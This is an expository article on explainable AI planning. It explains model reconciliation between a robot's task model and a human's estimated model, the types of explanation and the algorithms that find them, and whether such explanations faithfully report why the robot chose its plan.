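# Faithfulness of robot explanations and model reconciliation in explainable planning

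## Planning, mental models and why robots are asked to explain

Explainable planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies machines that plan their own actions and have to explain those plans to people. Such a machine takes a goal, works out a sequence of actions that should reach it, and carries them out, often in front of someone who would have acted differently. Model reconciliation is one way to answer when that person asks why. The machine corrects selected mistakes in the person's understanding of its task until the person also sees its plan as the best one.

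The field's standard example is a search robot in a damaged building, and *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple version. The robot has to get from P1 to P17 while a human commander outside follows its progress on a map. Both started with the floor plan from before the disaster. The robot has since updated its copy, but the commander's is out of date. On the commander's map, the best route runs through P7 and down a corridor to P15, then through P16 to P17. The last leg of that route, from P16 to P17, is actually impassable, and the way from P2 to P3 is clear, so the robot sets off toward P2. To the commander this looks like a pointless detour, or worse, because the commander's map shows a fire between P2 and P3.

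The robot has made no mistake, and the commander has made none either, given the map. If the robot reports those two facts, the commander can redo the reasoning and will arrive at the robot's route.

### What a planner works with

A planner, the program that works out what to do, works only on a description of the building. In classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome, this description has five parts, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati write as M = ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩ in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024).

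F is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at P1" or "the way from P2 to P3 is clear". A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. I is the initial state. G is the goal, which lists the facts that must hold at the end; any other fact may be true or false. A is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. C gives every action a cost.

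To move from P1 to P2, for instance, the robot must be at P1 and the way must be clear. After the move, "at P2" is true and "at P1" is false. The robot can take action a in state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is (s \ dels(a)) ∪ adds(a), where pre(a) is the set of facts the action requires, and adds(a) and dels(a) are the sets of facts it makes true and false.

A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no valid plan has a lower cost. Optimality therefore depends on how the problem is described. Changing one fact in the initial state may make a different plan optimal or make the old one invalid. The robot's plan is optimal on the robot's map but invalid on the commander's, where a fire blocks the route.

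### The human model and the foil

The robot plans with a description of its task called the robot model, M_R, which covers the situation, the actions, their costs and the goal. M_R may be wrong about the world, since a sensor can miss a hole in the floor. The commander has beliefs about what M_R contains, but the robot cannot inspect them and has to work from an estimate of them called the human model, M_H. Despite its name, M_H does not describe what the commander wants or can do.

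That guess is hard to make. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015) described the human's understanding of a robot as inherently hidden, hard to convey and possibly quite different in form from anything the robot uses. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, the founding paper on model reconciliation by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), set this difficulty aside and took M_H as given, in the same planning language as M_R, which left it free to concentrate on computing explanations. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects that assumption as unrealistic for robots that assist people, who can hardly be expected to write out everything they believe about the robot.

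People ask for explanations when an agent's behaviour doesn't match their mental model of it, even when the behaviour isn't wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which everyone in the room would want explained. People ask for fewer explanations as their model of the agent improves. They also ask fewer questions of an agent they trust, even when its behaviour puzzles them.

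Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, point out that "why did you do A?" is often short for "why did you do A, when I would have done B?" Philosophers call what happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a good answer depends on identifying the right foil. For example, "she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the questioner expected her to leave it closed. It is useless if the questioner expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot explains both actions.

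For plans, the foil may be a complete alternative, like the commander's route through P7, or a partial one. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats "why is this action not in the plan?" as a question about every plan that contains the action. The foil for a bare "why this plan?" is every other plan.

### Three subjects of a "why" question

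Suppose the commander asks why the robot went to P2. One true answer, about the action's place in the plan, is that P2 leads to P3, which is on the way to P17. Another, about the model behind the plan, is that nobody can get from P16 to P17. A third, about the algorithm that found the plan, is that the planner searched the branch through P2 first because it had the lowest estimated cost.

The purpose of an action in a plan may not be obvious. Fox and colleagues cite a planner that reverses the current through a transformer in an electricity network early in the afternoon. The network doesn't need this at that hour, but the action prepares it for the evening peak, when demand will be too high to reconfigure it. For an operator who has lost track of a long plan, pointing out the evening peak fully explains the action.

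Explanations of the algorithm suit the people who build planners. Many planners choose actions with a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance left to the goal, and Fox and colleagues doubt that describing those steps in English helps people who don't build planners. They also warn against answers that are too general, such as "because it got me closer to the goal", which is true of nearly every action in nearly every plan. In their view, someone who asks for an explanation wants a piece of knowledge that the system must have and the questioner lacks.

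The model often contains that knowledge. Chakraborti and colleagues found in their survey that most work in explainable planning bases explanations on the model, because anyone who has the model can check that a plan is valid or optimal without knowing how the planner found it. The same explanation then works for any planner that returns the same plan, which is convenient for engineers and will be important to the question of faithfulness.

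*Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference, uses slightly different categories: the sequence of decisions, the algorithm, and the environment as the agent's world model represents it. The last category includes discrepancies between that model and reality. Any errors in M_R carry over to explanations taken from it.

### Explanation as soliloquy

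Builders of expert systems, the rule-based advice programs of the 1980s, already considered explanation essential to getting their programs used. In planning, Baier and colleagues trace explanation to systems that adapted old plans to new problems and stored a record of why each plan was valid. Later work used causal links, each of which connects an action to a later one whose precondition it satisfies. A chain of these links connects any useful action to the goal, and the program explains an action by presenting its chain.

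All of this happens inside the robot's own model. In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues called this kind of explanation a soliloquy because it takes no account of the listener. They allowed that it may work for an expert debugger who knows the system's internals. Such a person already roughly knows M_R and wants to check whether the planner used it properly.

The commander is in a different position, because the causal chain for the robot's first move does not rule out the foil, the route through P7. In the chain, moving to P2 makes it possible to move to P3, and so on to P17. Every link is correct, and the commander may infer that the robot regards the way to P3 as open. But no link concerns the route through P7, which is still usable on the commander's map.

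An explanation within the robot's model can help a layperson who shares that model completely but still doesn't see why a plan is best, since most people can't find the best of thousands of plans in their heads. Remedies for this problem include simplified versions of the model and dialogues in which the user proposes alternatives one at a time. Chakraborti and colleagues treat it separately from differences between models, which is where the 2017 argument applies.

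*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) finds that earlier work paid more attention to whether explanations were consistent from the agent's perspective than to whether they informed the user. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) observes that several approaches still aim for explanations that are good from the robot's point of view.

### Two remedies

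When M_R and M_H disagree about the best plan, the robot can change its plan or change the human model.

A plan that the robot chooses because it matches what the human expects is an explicable plan. Zhang and colleagues introduced the idea with a robot that has to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, and the people in the room don't know that, breaking the bulbs may well be its cheapest plan. To steer robots away from such choices they had the planner minimise

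cost(π) + α · dist(π, π_H),

where π is the robot's plan, π_H is the plan the human anticipates, dist measures how far apart the two are, and α sets how heavily the difference counts.

Since nobody can observe π_H directly, they estimated the second term from examples. People watched a plan unfold and labelled each action with the task it seemed to serve, if any, and a statistical model learned to predict the labels. In one illustration, a rover loads a box, drives away from the storage area and then drives straight back. The return trip gets no label because it seems to serve no task. A plan's explicability score is the share of its actions that get a label.

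Conforming to the human's expectations can raise the cost of the robot's plan. In the opening example, the robot could take a passage between P5 and P6 that both maps show as full of movable rubble. Clearing the rubble has a high cost, and the resulting plan is optimal on neither map. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) measured this trade-off in a mock search task. The robot's own optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5 units and needed about 2.5 facts of explanation. Fully explicable plans needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, while intermediate plans needed one fact and had a cost of 8.5. A robot with a poor radio link might reasonably accept a higher plan cost so that it has less to explain. Sometimes the robot cannot conform because it is unable to carry out the plan the human expects.

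The other remedy is to explain the plan through model reconciliation. The robot keeps its optimal plan and edits M_H, one fact or action description at a time, until the plan is also optimal in M_H.

### What planning took from Miller's survey

Tim Miller, then at the University of Melbourne, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to learn how people explain things to one another. He argued that AI researchers had been relying on their own intuitions about good explanations, which made them poor judges of what would help other people. Researchers in explainable planning adopted three of his four findings. The fourth, that citing probabilities persuades people less than citing causes, had little influence on work in classical planning, where outcomes are certain.

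Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, because people don't expect the complete cause of an event and instead pick one or two causes out of very many, with some bias. Explanations are social in that explainers fit them to what they think the listener already believes.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up that shares the 2017 paper's title, matched each property to a feature of the method. Working on the human model makes the explanation social. Requiring the plan to be optimal in the edited model makes it contrastive, since an optimal plan is at least as good as every foil. Looking for the fewest edits makes it selective. The fit is neat partly because the properties were matched to an algorithm that already existed, which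 its designers had supported in 2017 with other psychological work on explanation.

Even on the small map, a selective explanation leaves one of the commander's errors uncorrected. The two models differ in a third place, a door at P8, which is locked on the commander's map and unlocked on the robot's. The robot's two-fact explanation leaves the door out because the choice of route does not depend on it. The commander ends up right about the route but still believes the door is locked, which will matter if the next task is to send someone through P8.

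### Agreement and the reason for a decision

Miller also separates explanation from justification, which shows that a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. He notes that the person asking for an explanation wants to understand the decision, but the machine's designer may want that person to trust the machine. In that case, a less likely but more convincing explanation could serve the designer better than the true cause. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish the soundness of an explanation, a guarantee that it gives the real reason behind the decision, from how satisfied people are with it. They warn that people can be quite satisfied with a misleading explanation that matches what they want to hear.

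Model reconciliation tests an explanation by checking whether the plan is optimal in the edited human model, regardless of how the robot arrived at the plan. Suppose the search robot never compared any routes and is repeating a route through P2 that an engineer stored the day before, which happens to be optimal. The explanation would be word for word the same. Both facts in it would be true and the commander would agree to the route, but the explanation would not mention the stored instruction that sent the robot to P2. The commander's agreement therefore doesn't show whether the explanation reported why the robot chose the route or only made the route acceptable.

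## Explanation as model reconciliation

In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues formulated model reconciliation as a search problem. Given M_R, M_H and a plan π* that is optimal in M_R, the robot looks for a small set of edits that makes π* optimal in M_H too. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review from October 2026, still uses this formulation.

### What counts as an edit

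The 2017 method treats each model as a set of short statements. Each statement either places a fact in the initial state or the goal, or gives an action a precondition, an effect or a cost. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is one example. An edit adds or removes one statement.

The robot may add a statement to M_H only if M_R contains it, and may remove one only if M_R lacks it. Each edit therefore removes one difference between the models. A solution always exists, because enough edits turn M_H into M_R, where π* is already optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues themselves pointed out that without this rule, the same search could produce false explanations.

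Under the rule, explanations must agree with M_R, not necessarily with the world. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021), the longer journal treatment, says that a robot can explain only what it believes. A robot that has missed a hole in the floor can therefore call the floor sound without breaking the rule. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the correctness of the agent's model among the field's usual assumptions. It defends this assumption by arguing that an agent explaining itself takes its own model to be accurate.

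Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan fails there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. If M̂ is the human model after the edits, the explanation is complete when

C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂).

In the 2017 version, any edits that narrowed the gap between π* and the best plan counted as an explanation, and completeness was an extra property. The 2021 version makes completeness part of the definition. It allows π* to tie with other plans for the lowest cost, but when the human asks about a particular foil, π* must have a strictly lower cost than that foil.

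All of this assumes that the human can find the lowest-cost plan in any model as reliably as the planner can. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by accepting any plan whose cost is within a fixed margin of the optimum.

### The Fetch robot's two models

Both papers illustrate the method with Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. The robot starts at location 1 with an empty hand and has to carry a block from there to location 2. The two models have the same starting state and goal, and they describe picking up and putting down in the same way.

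The two models differ on moving and tucking. In M_R, the robot can move only with its arm tucked (the arm rule) and its torso lowered (the torso rule). Tucking the arm also lowers the torso (the tuck effect), because the arm then has to rest on the base. M_H contains none of these three statements, so in M_H the robot can move at any time and tucking affects only the arm. In both models the robot can also crouch, which only lowers the torso.

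The robot plans to pick up, tuck, move and put down, which costs 4 if each action costs 1. The human expects it to pick up, move and put down, which costs 3, and sees the tuck as a wasted step. M_H and M_R differ in three ways, so there are eight possible models from M_H to M_R, and the action descriptions determine what happens in each.

| Statements the human has learned | Cheapest plan | Cost | The robot's plan |
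|---|---|---|---|
| None (M_H) | pick up, move, put down | 3 | works, but costs 4 |
| Arm rule | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |
| Torso rule | pick up, crouch, move, put down | 4 | fails, torso still raised |
| Tuck effect | pick up, move, put down | 3 | works, but costs 4 |
| Arm rule and torso rule | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | 5 | fails, torso still raised |
| Arm rule and tuck effect | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |
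| Torso rule and tuck effect | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | 4 | optimal, in a tie |
| All three (M_R) | pick up, tuck, move, put down | 4 | optimal |

### Four explanations of one plan

The robot could correct every mistake about the actions in its plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a plan patch explanation. Moving and tucking are both in the plan, so the patch contains all three edits, and the robot's plan is optimal afterwards at a cost of 4. A plan patch is easy to compute but isn't guaranteed to be complete. For example, the human might also wrongly believe that the robot could push the block to location 2 in a single action. Pushing isn't in the plan, so the patch wouldn't correct that belief, and the human would still prefer to push.

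A model patch explanation corrects every difference between the models, including those that don't involve the plan. For Fetch, it consists of the same three edits. A model patch explanation is always complete, but it can be very long in a large domain.

The smallest complete explanation, called the minimally complete explanation (MCE), is the arm rule alone. Once the human knows this rule, the expected three-action plan fails at the move, and the robot's plan, with a cost of 4, is the lowest-cost plan left. Neither the torso rule nor the tuck effect is enough by itself.

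Later information can invalidate the MCE, however. Suppose the human reads in the manual that the torso must also be down. Knowing both rules but not the tuck effect, the human concludes that the robot must tuck and then crouch. The shortest plan now appears to have five actions, and the robot's four-action plan seems to fail. Both rules are true, but learning the second has overturned the explanation that the first provided. Sreedharan and colleagues defend leaving things out by comparing it to schools teaching Newton's physics before relativity.

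A monotonic explanation is a complete explanation that no further true statement about M_R can overturn. C(π*, M) = C*(M) must hold for M̂ and for every model that further permitted edits can reach from it. In Chakraborti and colleagues' Fetch example, the smallest such explanation, the MME, has two edits: the torso rule and the tuck effect. With these edits, the robot's plan costs 4 and no plan costs less, which remains true when the human learns the arm rule.

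Their MME doesn't contain the MCE. Smallest explanations need not be unique, and the table shows a second MME of the same size, the arm rule and the tuck effect, which does contain it. After the published MME, the human still believes the robot can drive with its arm out, a false belief that the method tolerates. Crouching and tucking then both cost 4 in the human's model, so if the human asks "why tuck rather than crouch?", the published MME fails the stricter test for a single foil. With the second MME, the arm rule would make the crouching plan fail, which would answer the question.

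### Searching from either end

To find an MCE, the 2017 algorithm starts at M_H and works towards M_R. It keeps a queue of edited models, ordered by the number of edits. At each step it takes a model with the fewest edits and computes an optimal plan for it. If the robot's plan is also optimal in that model, the search ends. If not, the algorithm adds to the queue every model it can reach with one more permitted edit.

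For Fetch, the search starts with M_H, where the robot's plan costs 4 and the best plan costs 3. The algorithm then queues three models with one edit each. It may try the torso rule or the tuck effect first and fail, but it tries all three single edits before any pair, so it always finds the arm rule. The search never removes the arm rule from M_R to test whether the robot would then plan differently.

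Among models with equally many edits, the algorithm first tries changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan that currently looks best. A change to any other action can't eliminate the remaining gap in quality between the two plans. This ordering doesn't shorten the search for Fetch, where all three differences concern moving or tucking.

The search for an MME starts at M_R and looks for the largest set of statements that the robot can safely withhold. For Fetch, withholding either the arm rule or the torso rule leaves the plan optimal. Withholding the tuck effect makes the plan fail, so the algorithm rules out every larger set that includes it without any more planning. The only pair left to test is the two rules, and withholding both makes the three-action plan work again. The robot can therefore withhold at most one rule, and the explanation consists of the other rule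 and the tuck effect. The search tests five of the eight models.

### Explanation sizes and search times

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithms on four problems in each of three standard planning domains: BlocksWorld (stacking blocks), Logistics (delivering packages), and Rover (carrying out scientific tasks with a vehicle). They built each human model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the robot's actions, so the errors in these models did not come from real people.

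The BlocksWorld models had ten differences. The MCEs contained two or three edits and the MMEs three to five. The Rover models had roughly ten differences, and both kinds of explanation contained one or two edits. In Logistics, both kinds contained four or five of the five possible edits, so they were not much shorter than a full list of the differences. The MCE and MME were the same size in eight of the twelve problems, although the paper's rule of thumb is that an MCE is smaller.

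An MME usually took longer to find than an MCE. In Rover, the search took 2,000 to 3,800 seconds for MMEs and roughly 13 to 105 for MCEs. In Logistics, MMEs were faster to find, taking 9 to 14 seconds against 71 to 100 for MCEs. In most of the Logistics problems, withholding a single statement was enough to make the plan no longer optimal, so the search from M_R soon ran out of candidates.

In BlocksWorld, the search time for MCEs grew worryingly fast with the number of differences between the two models. Going from 3 to 10 differences increased the time from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds, or nearly two hours, on another. With n differences there can be 2ⁿ models to consider, and the algorithm has to solve a planning problem to optimality for each one.

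A faster version replaces the optimality test with three checks. The robot's plan must work in the edited model. Either that plan must cost less in the edited model than in M_H, or the human's expected plan must no longer work. Every action in the robot's plan must also contribute something that a later action or the goal requires. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the plan is optimal. In each of two Logistics problems, the faster version returned three edits when the smallest complete explanation had five, so its explanations were incomplete.

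These times are now out of date. In *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020) wrote both models as logical statements and used failed explanations to guide the search. Whenever a candidate fails, their algorithm finds a set of the robot's statements, at least one of which must appear in every successful explanation. The next candidate is the smallest selection that includes at least one statement from each set found so far. The first candidate to succeed is therefore as small as possible.

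Vasileiou and colleagues report that this approach is significantly faster than the 2017 search when explanations are long or the models differ a lot. The problem remains hard in the worst case, because deciding whether an explanation of at most k statements exists is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

### When the robot is unsure of M_H

Faster algorithms don't help a robot that has the wrong idea of what the human believes. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore let M_H contain uncertain statements. Each uncertain statement f has a probability p(f) of being in the human's real model. With k uncertain statements there are 2ᵏ possible human models, and the likelihood of any one of them is

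L(M) = ∏ p(f) over the uncertain statements in M × ∏ (1 − p(f)) over those not in M.

The robustness R(E) of an explanation E is the total likelihood of the models in which it works:

R(E) = Σ L(M), over every possible model M in which π* is optimal once the human accepts E.

An explanation with R(E) = 1 works whichever model is the real one, and the 2021 paper calls it conformant.

In the Fetch example, suppose the robot is sure that the human knows neither the arm rule nor the tuck effect, but thinks there is a 30% chance that the human already knows the torso rule. The MCE, which is the arm rule alone, works only if the human doesn't know the torso rule, so its robustness is 0.7. Adding the tuck effect produces one of the two MMEs and raises robustness to 1. This is because, when the robot is unsure only about how much of M_R the human already knows, a monotonic explanation computed for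 the least informed human works for all the others.

Planning separately in all 2ᵏ models would be slow, so the algorithm plans with two extreme ones. The most permissive model gives every doubtful statement whichever value makes the goal easier to reach, and the most restrictive model gives each the value that makes it harder to reach. If π* is optimal in the permissive model and works in the restrictive one, it is optimal in every possible model. With sixteen possible models, this took 292 seconds, compared with 936 for handling them one by one, but with two models it saved no time.

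A robot can also use this method to give one explanation to a whole team. It treats statements that appear in all the listeners' models as certain, and those that appear in only some of the models as doubtful.

Conformant explanations tend to include things people already know. In one rescue example, a robot gives a commander three facts, including one the commander already knew, that clearing rubble requires working hands. With a contingent explanation, the robot avoids this by first asking, for example, whether the commander knows that a certain path has collapsed. If the answer is yes, the robot's plan may already be optimal in every model the commander might still have, in which case no explanation is needed.

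The algorithm chooses what to ask by scoring each question as the cost of the better answer plus γ times the cost of the worse one. Both answers count equally when γ = 1, and lowering γ favors questions whose better answer has a low cost, even if the worse answer has a high one. Sreedharan and colleagues set γ to 0.4 in their tests.

Asking the human questions didn't usually make the exchange shorter. The questions and edits together outnumbered the edits in the conformant explanation in 19 of the 30 test problems, and they were fewer in only 4. A third algorithm guesses at the doubtful statements and has the human confirm the guesses. It found its first answer in under 30 seconds on every problem, whereas the conformant search sometimes needed almost half an hour. It doesn't guarantee a short explanation, and in one case it produced nine edits where two would have been enough.

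### Statements to add and statements to remove

The logical version of the problem applies to more than plans. In the 2024 formulation by Vasileiou and colleagues, the agent has a set of statements KB_α and the human has another, KB_h. A conclusion φ follows from KB_α but not from KB_h. An explanation is a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, where ε⁺ contains statements from KB_α to add to KB_h and ε⁻ contains statements to remove from KB_h, such that φ follows from (KB_h ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻.

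In their example, the agent believes "a", "if a then b" and "if a then c". The human believes "not a" and "if a then b", and wants to know why b is true. The explanation adds "a" to the human's beliefs and removes "not a". It leaves out "if a then c" because it isn't needed to derive b.

The definition is looser than the 2017 one. It requires the added statements to come from the agent's set, but it doesn't require the agent to reject the removed ones. The 2020 algorithm adds this condition, since it resolves contradictions by removing only statements that the human holds and the agent doesn't.

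The 2024 paper also handles human beliefs that come in degrees, by attaching a weight to each of the human's statements and deriving probabilities from the weights. A good explanation then raises the probability of φ for the human and conflicts as little as possible with what the human already believes. An explanation can therefore succeed partly, which the strict optimality test doesn't allow.

### Finding the differences in conversation

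Dung and Son (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, use no initial estimate of M_H. Their robot proposes a plan with an explanation, which is empty at first. The human can accept, point out that some of the information is redundant, say why the plan wouldn't work, or offer a lower-cost plan. The robot uses each reply to work out what to correct next. The method assumes that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and communicate without errors.

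In one example, block a starts on top of block b, and the goal is to have b on top of a. The robot plans to unstack a, put it down, pick up b and stack it on a. The human proposes to stack b on a straight away. The robot answers that it has to be holding b first. The human then proposes picking up b and stacking it, learns that nothing may be on top of b when the robot picks it up, and agrees with the robot's plan.

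The models still differ, because the human doesn't know that unstacking one block from another requires the first to be on the second. The robot would find this out only if a later problem led the human to suggest an impossible unstacking, as happens in Dung and Son's second example.

In their experiments, a program played the human and computed optimal plans to reply. Agreement took between one and seven rounds. The slowest dialogue took 4,124 seconds, of which 4,120 were spent on planning. The 2017 system solved the same problem in 23 seconds, but it had access to M_H.

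Real users are unlikely to answer with optimal plans. The wheelchair robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* requires much less of them. If a user asks why it can't grasp a greenish cup, a language model first looks for the cup among the kinds of object the robot knows. It then checks whether the robot could perform the action after all, whether a cup of that kind is in the current scene, and whether a precondition is missing. The explanation is the first mismatch it finds.

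The user can also disagree with the robot. If the robot says that it can't use the microwave because the door is closed, the user may reply that the door is open, and the robot then updates its own model. Reconciliation previously only changed M_H to fit M_R, but here it can also change M_R to fit M_H. However, the method only explains why an action isn't possible, and no longer tests whether a plan is optimal for the user.

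### Predicting what people find puzzling

It's also possible to skip the human model altogether and learn how people react. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, trained a program to predict whether a person would find a given step puzzling after reading a given set of messages. The robot then chooses the set of messages m that minimises

cost(m) + α · (number of steps still predicted to be puzzling).

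The factor α sets how much a puzzling step matters compared with the effort of communicating. The formula does not require the messages to be true.

One study tested this with a warehouse robot that picks up a fragile box and detours to an inspection station. Forty-five people recruited online saw the robot's movements, along with explanatory messages in random order, and said which steps made sense. The study excluded seven people who had found nothing puzzling before reading any message. A decision tree trained on data from the other 38 scored 0.935 in cross-validation. Most steps of a sensible route probably puzzle nobody, so part of that score may reflect easy predictions.

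The learned program predicted that one message would be enough to explain the detour, namely that fragile boxes need inspection at the station. People could work out for themselves that the box must be fragile. The MCE for this domain is longer because the formal method assumes that people change only the beliefs they are told to change. Learning from people's reactions captures this kind of inference, as long as future users know about as much as the people who supplied the data.

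### Explaining why there is no plan

Every version so far explains something the robot can do. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) covers the opposite case, in which the human expects a plan to work but the robot can't find any. The robot has to edit the human's model until the expected plan no longer works in it. Hybrid systems combine discrete steps, such as driving from one cell of a warehouse to the next, with quantities that change continuously, such as the charge in a battery.

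In Sarwar's main example, the battery starts with 10 units of charge. It normally drains 2 units per unit of time, but 4 in cells where oil has spilled. The human doesn't know about the oil or some of the obstacles. The algorithm lists the routes that look possible on the human's map, up to a maximum length, and deals with them one at a time.

The algorithm first ignores the battery and checks whether the robot's map contains the same route. If an obstacle blocks one of the cells, that is the explanation, and the algorithm discards every other route that makes the same impossible move. If the route is clear, it checks whether the battery would last according to the human's own figures. If it wouldn't, the human had no reason to expect that route and there is nothing to explain. The algorithm checks the remaining routes against the robot's figures, where they must fail, and extracts a smallest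 set of constraints that can't all hold together. In one case, these constraints point to two oily cells on the way to the charging station, where the battery runs out.

Explaining why a single route fails took 0.2 seconds on average. Dealing with every route took an average of 1,387 seconds over twelve runs, mostly because one run, with almost 99,000 routes, took more than three and a half hours. Nine of the runs finished in under four seconds. The algorithm can show the human where the battery runs out, but it doesn't yet correct the human's figure for how fast the battery drains there, which Sarwar leaves to future work.

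## What a faithful explanation must be faithful to

Making a plan optimal in the human model is a formal stand-in for convincing someone. Machine learning research calls an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people and "faithful" if it reports how the machine reached its decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations its usual form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they trace the word "faithful" back to 1985. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the output. It can be either one without the other. They worry that if a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the judge sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

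People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the system well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. They also exclude how well people perform with an explanation's help, and they show why with an imagined text classifier that highlights random meaningful words as its reasons when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the classifier works. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and calls its pursuit an ethical issue.

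### Model, choice and computation

For a robot that plans, "reasoning process" could mean its model, its choice of plan, or its planner's computation. The smallest complete explanation of why the Fetch robot tucks its arm before driving is the rule that moving requires a tucked arm. This explanation is faithful to the model if M_R contains the rule. It is faithful to the choice if the robot would have chosen another plan without the rule. It is faithful to the computation if the planner used the rule during its search.

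Whether the real Fetch would topple with its arm out is a separate question of accuracy about the world. *Order Matters* (2020), which studies how a robot should order the parts of an explanation, notes that explaining may lead to an error report if the robot's model is wrong. Suppose the search robot says that the way from P2 to P3 is clear, but the commander sees flames there on a camera. The statement is false but faithful to the robot's map, so the commander knows what to correct. If the robot had instead offered a true fact that played no part in its planning, the explanation would not have revealed the error.

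*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) defines faithfulness by the model and also tests whether each cited fact matters. An operator of Earth observation satellites may ask why the scheduler rejected an image request. Khan's program forces the request into the schedule. If no valid schedule remains, it removes the constraints one at a time, discards any whose removal leaves the conflict in place, and keeps the rest as the explanation. The operator might learn that the only usable pass over the target clashes with a pass that serves another order. If a valid schedule exists, the program lists the orders the request would displace and the value the mission would lose.

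All 15 cited constraints that Khan checked passed. An explanation program built separately from the scheduler gave the wrong cause in 29% of cases, such as full storage when the actual obstacle was a missing link to a ground station. These figures come from one scheduling problem, and Khan checked the explanations against the same constraints they were derived from, so the perfect score mainly shows that the method works as designed.

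Khan also counts it as a failure if an explanation changes when the solver runs again with a different random seed, the number that determines its arbitrary choices. This is reasonable for an explanation of the model, which the seed doesn't affect, but an explanation of the computation should change whenever a new seed changes the search.

### The argument that model reconciliation is faithful

Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, suggest that explainable planning largely avoids the problem of faithfulness because an explanation can use the same symbols as the planner and compare the costs of plans directly. The remaining difficulty is then making the explanation easy to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg warn, however, that "interpretable by design" is a claim that needs testing like any other.

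1. The plan is optimal in M_R.
2. Every edit is true of M_R.
3. The edits make the plan optimal in the human model.
4. Therefore, the edits state the robot's reason for choosing the plan.

The first premise is part of Chakraborti and colleagues' 2017 definition, which covers only plans that are optimal in M_R. Many working planners return a plan that is good enough rather than optimal. Fox and colleagues reported, also in 2017, that several planners could minimise a plan's duration in domains with timing and numerical quantities, but almost none could minimise its total cost.

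Suppose the planner in the Fetch example returns a plan with a pointless crouch: pick up, tuck, crouch, move and put down. The plan costs 5. If an engineer gave it to the search for the smallest complete explanation, the search would return the arm rule and the torso rule, because no plan costs less for a human who has learned only those two. Both edits are true of M_R, but the explanation hides the planner's mistake, since the robot could have done the job at a cost of 4.

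For a plan like this, Wachowiak and colleagues say the explanation must give the reason the planner missed the optimum or the reason its plan is still sufficient. Fox and colleagues propose a procedure that would at least expose the waste. The program follows the plan up to the disputed step, inserts the human's alternative and plans again from there. If the human suggests moving immediately after the tuck, the new plan costs 4, and the human can compare it with the original.

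The second premise holds because edits must agree with M_R, at least while the robot uses only its planner's terms. The third premise holds if the robot has estimated M_H correctly and the human reasons as well as a planner, but it concerns the listener. The argument thus draws a conclusion about what determined the robot's choice from what M_R contains and what persuades a particular person.

The first person knew none of the three statements about moving and tucking, and the arm rule was enough. A second person already knows that the torso must be down, but doesn't know the arm rule or that tucking lowers the torso. For this person, the smallest complete explanation is just that tucking lowers the torso. The two explanations share nothing, although the robot made only one decision. Each could be part of a larger reason, as when a doctor mentions different causes of an illness to a patient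 and to a colleague. But neither can be the whole reason, and the method doesn't establish that either one affected the robot's choice.

### Deleting the arm rule

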